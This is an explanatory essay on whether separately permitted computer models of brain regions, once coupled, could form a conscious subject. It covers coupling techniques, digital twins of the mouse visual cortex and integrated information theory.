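# Linking Separately Permitted Brain-Region Models into a Larger Whole

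## Region models, permits and the argument from assembly

A region model is a computer model of the activity of one part of a brain, such as the visual cortex. Neuroscientists build two main kinds. Researchers train a digital twin on recordings from an animal until it predicts how particular real neurons respond. A biophysical simulation uses equations to compute the voltages of simulated neurons and the currents at their synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Either kind lets a laboratory run experiments that would be slow or impossible in living tissue, such as switching off one class of cell everywhere at once or following a simulated seizure as it spreads.

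Most region models of mammals are small. Scientists have basic models of every neuron in a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly. For the mouse, which has roughly 70 million neurons, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* mentions only models of regions, such as one of 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners built a much larger biophysical simulation of the mouse cortex, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. It has 86 connected regions, 26 billion synapses and nearly ten million neurons, about one-seventh of the number in a mouse's brain.

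Project leaders also use "digital twin" for something broader. Natalia Mesa reported in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) that a Stanford institute plans to build a twin of the entire human brain. The twin will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners measure the pooled activity of many neurons, so the model would not predict the activity of single cells. Because it would model the whole brain, a permit that names one brain region would not cover it.

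### Four regions, a subject and a whole brain

The visual cortex, at the back of the head, turns signals from the eyes into information about edges, movement, shape and colour. The motor cortex, a strip over the top of the brain, helps to plan voluntary movements and sends commands for them toward the spinal cord. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps aims and recent facts in mind and helps to choose between actions. The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, relays nearly all sensory signals to the cortex (smell is the main exception). It also relays signals between cortical areas and helps to regulate alertness.

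These regions are densely connected in both directions. The thalamus passes visual signals to the visual cortex, which sends back many more fibres than it receives. The motor and prefrontal cortex each form loops with their own parts of the thalamus. The prefrontal cortex acts on visual areas both through direct fibres and through the areas in between. Anyone who models one region alone has to replace its connections to the others with something simpler, such as recorded input or random background activity.

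A subject is a being that has experiences. "Sentience" often means something narrower. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch uses it for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A creature that saw colours but had no good or bad feelings would be a subject without being sentient in his sense. A regulator who worries about suffering still has reason to ask whether something is a subject, because only a subject can suffer.

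Whole brain emulation means a running model of an entire brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines both "emulation" and "whole" more strictly. An emulation has to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. The report calls a model that only gets the outputs right a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The report counts an emulation as whole only if it includes at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

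That percentage is a convention for comparing models, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave ethics and consciousness aside. If a regulator used it as the legal boundary of a forbidden whole brain, a model could fall far short of the boundary and still perhaps have everything that experience needs. The human cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, holds 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, so a model of a human brain without its cerebellum would contain only about a fifth of the neurons. Yet Birch finds no evidence that the cerebellum helps to generate conscious experience, and he cites a person born without one who had trouble with movement but otherwise normal cognitive development.

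### Why permit regions and forbid whole brains

Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Someone who shares that worry but wants to preserve the neuroscience has to decide which models to allow, and may be tempted to decide by anatomy. A region-by-region rule permits or forbids each region model based on what it contains, regardless of what it is connected to. Under such a rule, a laboratory could keep studying epilepsy in a simulated patch of cortex, but nobody could lawfully simulate a whole mouse brain.

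There is a decent case for the rule. A faithful emulation of a whole mouse brain would behave as the mouse does, and for the same internal reasons, so anyone who thinks the mouse has feelings would need a further reason to deny that the emulation has them. A model of an isolated region gives much less cause for concern. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. If that principle were extended to parts of brains, a model of the visual cortex would be compared with a piece of visual cortex rather than with a mouse that sees. The rule is also easy to administer, because an official can check which region a model covers without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true. This is useful because Birch reports no scientific consensus on the neural basis of sentience in any animal.

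The region-by-region rule is an idea for discussion. No legislature appears to have enacted one for computer models, and no worked-out version seems to have been published, although a funder could put one into its grant conditions without attracting much notice. Legislators who have acted on machine consciousness have mostly taken a different approach. Tony Rost's opinion essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted theirs. None of the nine texts provides for scientific review or an expiry date. Such laws fix the legal status of AI systems in advance without restricting what anyone may build. If their definitions of AI turned out to cover brain models,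 an assembled brain would legally count as non-conscious.

The closest rule to a region-by-region one is the "brainstem rule" that Birch proposes for brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Under this rule, people should treat an organoid as a candidate for sentience if it develops a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles, or if it grows nerve connections into one. The rule therefore covers connections to a region as well as the region itself. Connections already matter for living tissue because researchers also fuse organoids that resemble different regions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* includes these multi-region "assembloids" among the more sophisticated models.

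### Four permits and a fifth laboratory

Suppose a country adopts the rule. One laboratory obtains a permit for a model of the mouse's visual cortex, another for the motor cortex, a third for the thalamus and a fourth for the prefrontal cortex. Each stays within its permit and publishes its model, as good scientific practice requires. A fifth laboratory downloads all four and couples them, meaning it runs them together so that the output of one changes the state of another. It starts with a single link from the thalamus to the visual cortex, then adds the return path, and keeps adding links until signals travel both ways between all the regions that exchange them in the animal. The fifth laboratory has built no region model of its own, and every neuron it simulates belongs to a model that was built under a permit.

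An official who says the fifth laboratory needed a permit because the finished assembly is a new model covering four regions has replaced the region-by-region rule with one that considers what each model is joined to.

The worry that the example raises can be set out as an argument, the argument from assembly:

1. No single permitted region model is a subject.
2. Coupling can give a whole properties that none of its parts has.
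3. Being a subject may be such a property.
4. Under a region-by-region rule, officials inspect only the parts.

Therefore the rule could permit every step toward a subject.

Let M₁ to M₄ be the four models and C the connections between them. The rule's verdict, R(M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄), does not depend on C, so it is the same whether the models are unconnected or densely connected. If premise 3 holds, whether there is a subject is given by S(M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄, C), which can change when only C changes. For a set of models where it does, R must be wrong in one case, because it either permits the subject or forbids four harmless programs that sit unconnected on four servers.

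### Where the argument can fail

Premise 2, that coupling can produce new properties, is the safest of the four. An inverter is an electronic part that outputs the opposite of its input. A single inverter can't store anything, and two in a one-way chain only reproduce the original signal after a short delay. But if each inverter's output is connected to the other's input, the pair can store one bit. When the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which holds the first at 1. The opposite state is stable for the same reason. An inspector who tested inverters one at a time would never find this memory, because explaining it takes both the parts and the wiring. How much coupling produces new properties in brain models is an engineering question, and the evidence is which models researchers have actually coupled and what the coupled models then did.

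Coupled region models need not have any particular new property, and people make mistakes about parts and wholes in both directions. The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has a property because each part has it, such as concluding that a wall weighs three kilograms because every brick does. The opposite error is to infer that the whole lacks a property because each part lacks it, such as concluding that a wall is too low to stop a horse because every brick is. (Logicians often treat the two as one mistake, since all the parts can share the lack of a property.) An official who reasons that the assembly is harmless because none of the four models is a subject makes this second error. A critic commits the fallacy of composition if he finds brain-like activity in each of the four models and concludes that the assembly must have the organised activity of a brain.

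Some properties that every part lacks are also missing from the whole, though. If no part of a machine has an electric charge, the machine has none. The dispute over premise 3 is therefore about whether being a subject is like charge, which depends only on the charges of the parts, or like the memory of the two inverters, which depends on how they are connected. Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers. Some human cases are also relevant, including patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and twins whose brains are joined.

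There are two ways to reject premise 3. The first is to hold that no computer could ever have experiences. On that view the fifth laboratory has done nothing wrong, but neither would someone who ran a whole mouse brain, so the rule has no purpose. Opinion on machines in general is divided. The Regulatory Review essay cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median answer gave AI systems a 25 to 30 percent chance of some "inner experience" within a decade. The second way, which is more useful to a defender of the rule, is to say that experience may depend on one particular region. A rule forbidding that region would then cover every system that has experiences, however its other regions are connected. Birch treats it as a realistic possibility that mechanisms centred on the midbrain, an old structure beneath the cortex, can support a minimal form of sentience without any cortex. He also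 treats it as a realistic possibility that sentience needs mechanisms found only in primates, for example in their prefrontal cortex. Nobody currently knows which region a regulator would have to forbid.

Researchers also dispute premise 1, that no single permitted model is a subject. One theory that Birch discusses ties consciousness to a kind of feedback found within the visual areas, and a good model of the visual cortex might already contain that feedback. Another, in its full form, implies that any system whose parts are causally integrated has some kind of experience. Digital twins may not be safe just because they only predict. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, conjectures that models trained purely to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could come to have its conscious states, even if nobody understands the mechanism. He sees no barrier in principle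 to building them from brain scans, given enough data, though he doubts that present scans would do. His evidence is thin for so large a claim. He relies on findings such as the feelings, images and urges to move that surgeons can evoke in awake patients by stimulating the brain with electricity. These findings show that an outside cause can produce a conscious state in a living brain, but they don't show that a predictive program has one. His conjecture also concerns models of whole organisms more than models of single regions.

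If premise 1 is false, the argument fails as stated, but the problem with the rule is worse, because officials would already be issuing permits for subjects before anyone linked the models.

Premise 4 is true by definition, so the only way to avoid it is to change the rule. Researchers, like lawyers, can also count parts and ignore connections. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for how much of a brain a model includes puts one whole brain area and several interacting areas at the same level. Whether the fifth laboratory could soon find four models worth coupling is a separate, practical question that depends largely on how fast brain mapping expands from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex toward the whole cortex.

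## How region models are joined, and what has been joined so far

The fifth laboratory would have work to do before its four downloads could affect one another, because region models from different groups rarely share a format. One may output the exact time each simulated neuron fires and another only an average firing rate for the whole region, and their time steps may differ in length. Whoever couples the models also has to decide which signals each one sends, where they go and how long they take to arrive.

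*Arbor-TVB* (Hater, Courson and colleagues, 2025) describes joining brain-region models using two existing programs. Arbor computes the voltages of individual simulated neurons. The Virtual Brain (TVB) simulates an entire brain more coarsely, with one small set of equations for the average activity of each region. The team started with a 98-region TVB model of a mouse brain and replaced the equations for one region with a network of Arbor neurons.

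### Coupling step by step

The wiring comes from a table that gives, for every pair of regions, the strength of their connection and the length of the fibres between them. (Hater's team calls this table a connectome, although it lists whole regions and no single neurons or synapses.) TVB then computes the total input to region i as

xᵢ = ωJSᵢ + GJ Σₖ cᵢₖSₖ + I₀

Here Sᵢ is the average activity of the synapses in region i, J is a fixed synaptic strength, cᵢₖ is the strength of the connection between regions i and k, and I₀ is a constant background input. The first term is the region's effect on itself, scaled by ω. The sum is the combined effect of all the other regions, and G scales all of those connections equally.

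If G is zero, the sum disappears and the program runs 98 unconnected region models, with the equations inside each region unchanged. Hater and colleagues set G to 0.096, and they note that, depending on G, the network can have several stable states, some with high activity and some with low. This working brain model illustrates premise 2 of the argument from assembly, because the states the whole network can settle into depend on G, which belongs to no single region. An official who examined the regions one at a time would have no reason to ask for G.

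The two programs run separately, possibly on different machines, and exchanging data after every time step would slow both of them down. They can exchange data less often because a signal takes time to travel between brain regions, so nothing that happens in one region can affect another sooner than the shortest delay in the table. If the delays between three regions are 4, 7 and 10 milliseconds, each program can simulate 4 milliseconds on its own and then exchange everything it produced. A spike that left at 1 millisecond arrives at 5 milliseconds at the earliest, so the receiving program gets it in time and loses no accuracy by waiting. The method requires a delay greater than zero on every connection, and the time step has to divide the shortest delay evenly.

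The programs also need a translator, because Arbor's neurons send spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which one neuron acts on another, whereas TVB works with smoothly changing averages. The translator can turn spikes into an average by counting them in each short interval, or by computing a quantity that behaves like the calcium in a living cell, which rises after each spike and then fades over about a tenth of a second. Hater's team ran the same network with both methods to compare what reached the other regions. In the opposite direction, the translator treats TVB's activity values as average firing rates and generates spikes to match.

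Averaging spikes across neurons discards information about which neurons fired and how often. If 100 neurons fire 500 spikes in one second, the average is five spikes per neuron, whether ten neurons fired rapidly or all of them fired slowly. A link that carries only this average can indicate that the visual cortex is active, but not what it is responding to. TVB lets users exchange more than one variable per region, so links can carry more information. Two assemblies with the same regions and wiring diagram can therefore differ greatly in how much one region can affect another.

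### One-way chains, two-way coupling and joint training

In a one-way chain, signals never return to the model that sent them. A laboratory could run a thalamus model on Monday and feed its saved output to a visual cortex model on Friday, and the visual cortex model would respond exactly as if both had run together. Two laboratories could build such a chain by email, and it would be odd to call the result one larger system when the two models never ran at the same time.

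Two-way coupling rules this out, because the output of the thalamus model on Monday would depend on signals from a visual cortex model that nobody had started yet. Returning signals also change how strongly both models respond. Suppose outside input alone would make region A fire at 10 spikes per second, and each region passes half of its rate to the other. In a one-way chain, A fires at 10 and B at 5. With a return path, A = 10 + 0.5B and B = 0.5A, so A settles at about 13.3 and B at 6.7. If each region passes on nine-tenths of its rate, A settles at about 53. If each passes on its full rate, the rates in this simple model grow without limit. In real brains, inhibitory neurons and other limits restrain such loops, but two region models that were stable separately may still become unstable when a laboratory joins them. The laboratory then has to retune them, so the models in the finished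 assembly differ somewhat from the ones that received permits.

A third approach is joint training, in which researchers fit one artificial neural network to recordings from several regions at once. IBM's *The brain in the machine* describes an example from Meta, TRIBE v2, which predicts the brain activity of people who watch films, listen to speech or read. Its developers trained it on data from different brain areas, people and tasks together. Joint training leaves no link that an official could inspect or order a laboratory to cut, because the regions were never separate models.

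### The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Today's assemblies consist mostly of simulations built from equations. Digital twins predict the activity of real neurons more accurately than any other models, but they are much harder to join. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin of the mouse visual cortex that illustrates this difficulty.

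The twin has four parts. The perspective part uses eye tracking to work out how the picture on a screen looked from the mouse's position. The modulation part turns the animal's running and pupil size into a changing estimate of how active and attentive it is. Both feed the core, which does most of the computing. The core extracts visual features from a series of video frames and has a recurrent component, so its present state depends partly on its earlier states. The readout predicts each recorded neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at the spot in the visual field to which that neuron responds.

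Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained a shared core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Then they froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings from each. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the recordings.

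With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with kinds of image absent from all the training, such as moving dots and drifting patches of stripes. For the stripes, 16 minutes of ordinary video gave a score above 0.55, which the models trained from scratch took over an hour to reach. Needing less data matters because researchers can record an animal for only so long. The team also fitted the twin to a mouse whose visual cortex was later sliced up to map its connectome, so they can still run experiments on a model of its neurons.

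The twin covers six visual areas, but it is not an assembly. In the animal, the primary visual cortex exchanges spikes with the neighbouring visual areas, whereas in the twin the predictions for every area come from the same core, and no predicted neuron affects any other. Removing all the readouts for one area would leave the predictions for the other five unchanged.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *OmniMouse*, collecting recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice in 323 sessions. Their model can predict neural responses to a video, forecast activity from earlier activity, or estimate the mouse's running speed and pupil behaviour from its neural activity. They taught it all of these tasks by hiding parts of the data in 119 different patterns and training it to fill in what was missing. It beat nearly all the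 specialised models they compared it with.

Predictions kept improving as Willeke and colleagues added data, but making the model bigger stopped helping beyond a moderate size. Language models have generally gained a great deal from size because text is so plentiful, whereas brain recordings are scarce, even for a region studied as heavily as the mouse visual cortex. The team observed steady improvement with more data, though it suggests that much larger datasets might bring sudden new abilities. More computing power alone would not give a laboratory equally good twins of the motor and prefrontal cortex.

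### How much like a visual cortex is the twin?

High scores do not show whether a twin reaches its predictions in a way at all similar to how the animal's brain produces the activity. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the internal units of the model that Wang's team had built. They showed the model drifting stripes and flowing patterns that moved in eight directions, recorded the units' responses and compared them with recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex.

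The recurrent component most closely resembled the visual cortex. Its activity separated the different patterns in much the same way and developed over time along similar paths. In the earlier layers, which matched less well, many units stayed strongly active whatever the pattern or direction, and Bertram and colleagues found no counterpart for them in the animal. The readout reached its accuracy by combining many specialised features, which they do not consider biologically plausible. The final output contained far more short-lived responses than the living cortex. They conclude that the model has learned reasonably well which responses follow which images, but that in its dynamics it is only a "partial digital twin".

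Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, found a related problem when they trained eight models of different design on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. Two of the models predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the team tried to read the angle of a set of stripes from each model's internal activity, they succeeded 78 percent of the time with one and 61 percent with the other, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Models with similar prediction scores can therefore differ internally, and anyone who coupled a second model to the internal activity of one of these two would get a different assembly depending on which they had chosen.

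This limits what anyone can infer from a twin. A twin that predicts a visual cortex well may lack feedback that is important in some theories of consciousness, and it may contain feedback that has no counterpart in the animal.

### Why two twins cannot simply be plugged together

If a laboratory had an equally good twin of the prefrontal cortex, there would be nowhere to attach it to the visual twin. The visual twin takes in video, eye position, running and pupil size, and has no input for signals from another region. Its outputs are also hard to use, because they predict what a microscope would record from particular neurons, and those neurons have no simulated fibres leading anywhere. Lima and colleagues expressly say that digital twins are not mechanistic models of cortical circuits.

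The recordings are also coarse. The microscopes used for OmniMouse sampled each neuron between 6 and 14 times a second, so several spikes can fall between two samples. The signals that regions exchange in a living brain depend on differences of a few milliseconds, which a model can't learn from these recordings. The dataset includes only excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire.

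The twins would also probably come from different animals. A readout is specific to one mouse, and that mouse's neurons have no exact partners in another. Wang's shared core worked in new mice after a short period of fitting, which suggests that mice have a lot in common, but this worked because the researchers could show every mouse the same kinds of video. They cannot give two mice the same input from the prefrontal cortex. To learn how the regions affect each other, they would need to record both in the same animal at the same time, and preferably switch one off to see what happens to the other.

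Another obstacle is that attaching a model of a second region to a twin can count that region's influence twice. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from how twins learn. The mouse had a whole brain when the researchers recorded it, so its visual cortex was already receiving signals from the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the rest of the brain. Suppose an image makes a visual neuron fire at 8 spikes per second, and feedback from the prefrontal cortex usually adds another 2. The recording shows 10, so a twin trained on it predicts 10. Attaching a prefrontal model that adds 2 raises the prediction to 12, which includes the prefrontal influence twice. Removing the extra 2 would require knowing how large it was, and the recording of the visual cortex doesn't contain that information. Biophysical simulations have a version of the same problem, but their stand-in for the missing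 regions is usually explicit, like the constant I₀ in TVB's equation, so a modeller can turn it down.

A crude coupling is still possible, because the visual twin already accepts running speed as input and a model of the motor cortex could supply it. That link would probably have little effect, since Wang and colleagues found that removing the entire modulation part lowered the twin's accuracy by only 2.8 percent. OmniMouse is a better starting point, because it accepts the activity of some neurons as input when it predicts the activity of others. If researchers recorded the visual and motor cortex together in enough mice, they could probably train a model of this design on both regions. The regions would then be joined through joint training, and a permit for a "visual cortex model" would cover only part of the result.

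### What researchers have joined

In Hater's case study, a simulated epileptic seizure started in the detailed region. The team surrounded each simulated neuron with a potassium bath and used the potassium concentration to control how the neuron fired. One test network had 90 neurons that fired steadily and 10 that behaved as in a seizure, all connected to one another. The team then followed the activity as it spread through the rest of the model brain.

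Hater and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it is a small one. A hundred neurons, each modeled as a simple sphere without branches, represented an entire brain region, and the other 97 regions were modeled as averages. But the coupling was two-way, and Arbor's interface allows for more than two simulators. Other researchers had earlier joined TVB to NEST, a program for larger networks of simpler neurons. A different team used TVB-Multiscale, a similar tool for linking TVB to finer-grained models, to simulate deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain.

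In 2023, Kuniyoshi and colleagues connected a brain model over the internet to a simulated mouse with a movable forelimb. The brain model consisted of spiking neurons in the motor and sensory cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum and thalamus. It sent signals to the limb's muscles and received signals back from the limb. The two models ran together on several computers, including Fugaku. The work mattered mainly because it showed that models on distant machines could stay synchronized. The fifth laboratory would therefore not need to have all four region models in one building, or even in one country.

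In a more recent model, Anand Pathak and his colleagues combined small circuits of a few neurons each into larger brain regions, with chemicals such as acetylcholine affecting how information moved between them. According to Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning*, the model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories as well as laboratory animals do, and with almost the same erratic progress. The team had not trained it on animal data. The model's behaviour also led the researchers to a group of neurons with surprising activity that they had overlooked in their animal recordings. This is better evidence for new properties than a spreading seizure is, because sorting the patterns required circuits in several regions to work together. The task was simple, though, and some members of the team have founded a company to sell applications of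 the model, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex is much larger than any of these. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), or roughly 2,900 synapses per neuron. It represents each neuron in enough detail to compute what happens in different parts of the cell. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state, with no visual stimulus or task. Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful computers, needed up to 32 seconds for each simulated second, according to the news report *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. At that speed, it would take a full day to simulate 45 minutes of activity.

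Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the simulation's authors, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He called the result a demonstration of technical feasibility and said that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take far more experimental data and model building. One reason, according to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues that Arkhipov co-wrote, is that recordings made without intervening in the brain often fit many different settings of a model. Another is that most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond.

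The Fugaku simulation is the closest anyone has come to running the four-laboratory example. However, one collaboration built it as a single model of the whole cortex, so it provides little evidence about how well models from rival laboratories would fit together. It also covers only the cortex, with no thalamus. Still, it shows that computing power is no longer a good reason to treat large assemblies as a distant prospect.

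### How close these are to continuously running systems

Everything described so far runs for a while and then stops. In *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins*, Muzy (2026) ranks brain models by how they run. At Level I, a model runs alone and starts afresh each time. At Level II, several models run together and share a state, which researchers reset before the next run. At Level III, the model runs continuously, and measurements from a living brain update it as they arrive. At Level IV, it also acts on that brain, for instance by controlling an implanted electrode.

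Arbor-TVB belongs at Level II. The Fugaku cortex appears to belong at Level I despite its size, because it is one model that takes in no live measurements. The visual twin also appears to belong at Level I. It would not count as a digital twin under the Muzy survey's definition, which requires a model to stay aligned with a living brain.

An assembly could run continuously and still rank low on this scale, because the scale measures contact with a living brain, which continuous operation doesn't require. Programmers routinely save the state of a long computation and load it again the next day. A laboratory that did this with Arbor-TVB would have an assembly with an unbroken history, still at Level II or just above it. The connection strengths in TVB's equation would stay the same, so the regions that TVB models would carry their activity forward without learning from it. Moving from a model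 that researchers reset to one that persists would therefore mostly take money and interest, but building one that learns over a long period, as a mouse does, would take much better knowledge of how synapses change.

### Models that start with the whole brain

Some researchers plan to build a single model from the start, so that they have no separate region models to join. Xiao-Jing Wang (2026), a neuroscientist at New York University, proposes one based on a connectome and known neuron types. It would learn many cognitive tasks and have the prefrontal cortex at its centre. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, the planned twin of the entire human brain, is much larger. According to The Transmitter, private donors are funding it, and the team plans to collect data for five years.

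The project will scan volunteers with two machines in turn. A powerful magnetic resonance scanner will show where activity occurs across the whole brain, to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors will show when it occurs, to within about a millisecond. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model made to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will become more detailed than either recording and rival what electrodes inside the brain could show. Nobody has demonstrated this yet, and The Transmitter's report mentions doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. If the hypothesis is wrong, the model will be far coarser than the mouse twins.

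Permits for single regions fit such a project badly. Hater's team could take one region out of TVB because TVB keeps the regions separate, but a network that learns from the whole brain at once may contain no separate piece that corresponds to the thalamus. The institute also intends to release its models freely, so other laboratories could extend them without involving whoever approved the original. And the project will grow by mental function, with ten campaigns that each add a new area of mental life to one model. The first will study people who watch and listen to everyday scenes while they pay attention, remember and describe what they experienced. That campaign would already bring in every brain region, so an official's list of the regions in the model would not change during the other nine.

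## Integrated information: when linked parts count as one system

Coupling changes what region models do, but judging whether it could also produce a subject requires a theory of consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, addresses this question more directly than its rivals because it includes a procedure for deciding which parts belong to one subject. Its central quantity, integrated information or Φ (phi), measures how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its parts taken separately.

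Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, starts from two features of experience. Each experience differs from a vast number of others that the person could have had, and each is a single whole. He compares a person with a one-megapixel camera, whose sensor has a million light detectors. If each is either on or off, the sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But the detectors don't affect one another, so the camera would work as well as before if its sensor were cut into a million pieces, while a brain cut up this way would not. Tononi concludes that consciousness needs both many possible states and parts that affect one another.

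### Finding the weakest link

To calculate Φ for a set of elements, a researcher first divides the set into two groups, A and B, and replaces the output of A with random noise, so that A sends B every signal it could possibly send. She then measures how much the state of B depends on what A sent:

EI(A→B) = MI(Aᴴᵐᵃˣ; B)

EI stands for effective information, MI for the number of bits the two groups share, and Hmax for the noise, which is as random as possible. She repeats the test from B to A, adds the two results, and does the same for every other way of dividing the set in two. Φ is the total for the weakest division, the one where the least information passes between the two groups relative to how much could pass.

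The two inverters that together store one bit can be divided in only one way. Noise in the first inverter completely determines the second, which gives 1 bit, and the return link gives another, so Φ is 2 bits. Φ falls to 1 bit without the return link and to zero without either link.

Tononi defines a complex as a set of elements that has a Φ above zero and is not part of a larger set with a higher Φ. He calls complexes the "subjects" of experience. Elements outside a complex can exchange signals with it without contributing to what it experiences.

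### Two networks of eight elements

Tononi calculated Φ for a small simulated network modelled on the two hemispheres of the brain. It has two groups of eight elements, joined by two-way links that stand for the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The linked network formed a single complex of 16 elements, with a Φ of 72 bits. When he cut the links, it split into two complexes of eight elements, each with a Φ of 61 bits. On this theory the cut turns one subject into two, and Tononi thinks the same happens when surgeons cut a patient's corpus callosum.

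Joining two such networks would turn two subjects into one. Tononi mentions other simulations in which two-way links joined small complexes into a large one with a high Φ. IIT therefore supports premise 3 of the argument from assembly, that being a subject may depend on how parts are connected. But it casts doubt on premise 1, that no single region model is a subject, because each half of Tononi's network already had most of the Φ of the whole. The inverters fit the argument better, since neither has any Φ until they are linked.

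The joined network has a Φ of 72 bits, far less than the two halves' total of 122. Φ values can't simply be added, because Φ depends only on what crosses the weakest division. An official who knew the Φ of every region model could not calculate the Φ of the assembly from those figures.

The network also has a seventeenth element, which stands for structures beneath the cortex. It sends signals to all the others, but adding it to the set lowers Φ from 72 bits to 10. The weakest division of the larger set presumably separates that single element from the rest, and one element can exchange very little information.

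Tononi also found that separate input pathways, output pathways and parallel loops did not join a complex when he attached them to it. He uses this to explain why people blinded by retinal damage still have visual dreams and why almost completely paralysed people remain conscious. If the motor cortex model in the fifth laboratory only passed commands outward, it would probably stay outside the subject, and so would a thalamus model that only relayed signals inward. Tononi left open whether the primary sensory areas and much of the prefrontal cortex are also wired this way. The region named on a permit is therefore not enough to determine whether the model would become part of a larger subject.

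Regions can belong to one complex without being directly linked. In another of Tononi's examples, 12 elements are divided into three groups of four. The "visual" and "auditory" groups connect only to the third group, yet all 12 elements form one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. Silencing the auditory group shrinks the complex to eight elements but lowers Φ only to 57 bits. A laboratory could therefore form a single complex by linking each of its other models to the prefrontal one, and a later drop in Φ of a few bits might mean that a whole region was no longer part of the complex.

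### The current measure and the exclusion postulate

The current version of the theory is IIT 4.0, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out in full. It keeps the idea of cutting a system at its weakest link but measures the loss differently. Tononi's 2004 figure describes what a network is capable of, whatever state it is in. The new one depends on the network's present state. Researchers first find the next state that the present one most specifically brings about, and then calculate how much less likely a cut would make it:

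φₑ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of that next state in the intact system, and p_cut is its probability when noise replaces the signals that cross the cut. If a cut lowers the probability from 1 to ¼, φₑ is 2. A matching calculation for the previous state gives φ꜀, and the smaller of the two at the weakest cut is φₛ, the integrated information of the system. Albantakis and colleagues use φₛ to find a subject's borders. They then calculate a second quantity, capital Φ, to measure how much experience there is inside those borders.

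In IIT 4.0, a cut can also remove signals in only one direction. If region A affects region B but B doesn't affect A, cutting the signals from B to A changes nothing, so φₛ is zero. A one-way chain of any length therefore can't be a single subject. Tononi's 2004 measure, by contrast, gave 10 bits to a one-way chain of four elements. Under IIT 4.0, Monday's thalamus model and Friday's visual cortex model are not one subject. Either region could still be a subject by itself if it had internal feedback.

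The 2004 theory also allowed complexes to overlap. The set of 17 elements counted as a complex alongside the set of 16 inside it, although its Φ was much lower. A later version by Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, includes an exclusion postulate, according to which every experience has definite borders. When several sets of elements overlap, only the one with the highest integrated information is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units. All three together have a φₛ of 0.13, but two of them have 0.17, so those two are the complex and the third is left out. (The new unit of measurement is different, so nobody should compare these figures with Tononi's 72 bits.)

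Exclusion makes the borders of a subject change abruptly. Suppose two region models exist as physical circuits, each with a φₛ of 5, and the pair together has a φₛ of 4.9. Each region is then a separate subject. If an engineer strengthens the links until the pair reaches 5.1, the pair becomes a single subject and neither region is one any longer. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, describe this as a "competition for existence" between a system and its parts.

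### Where links are too weak

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, calculated φₛ for several small networks to see what makes a system hold together. They compared φₛ with the total information that each network specified about its own past and future states. φₛ was 48 percent of that total in a network of four units with balanced connections, but 21 percent when four units formed two tight pairs with weak links between them. They call a weakly linked boundary like this a fault line.

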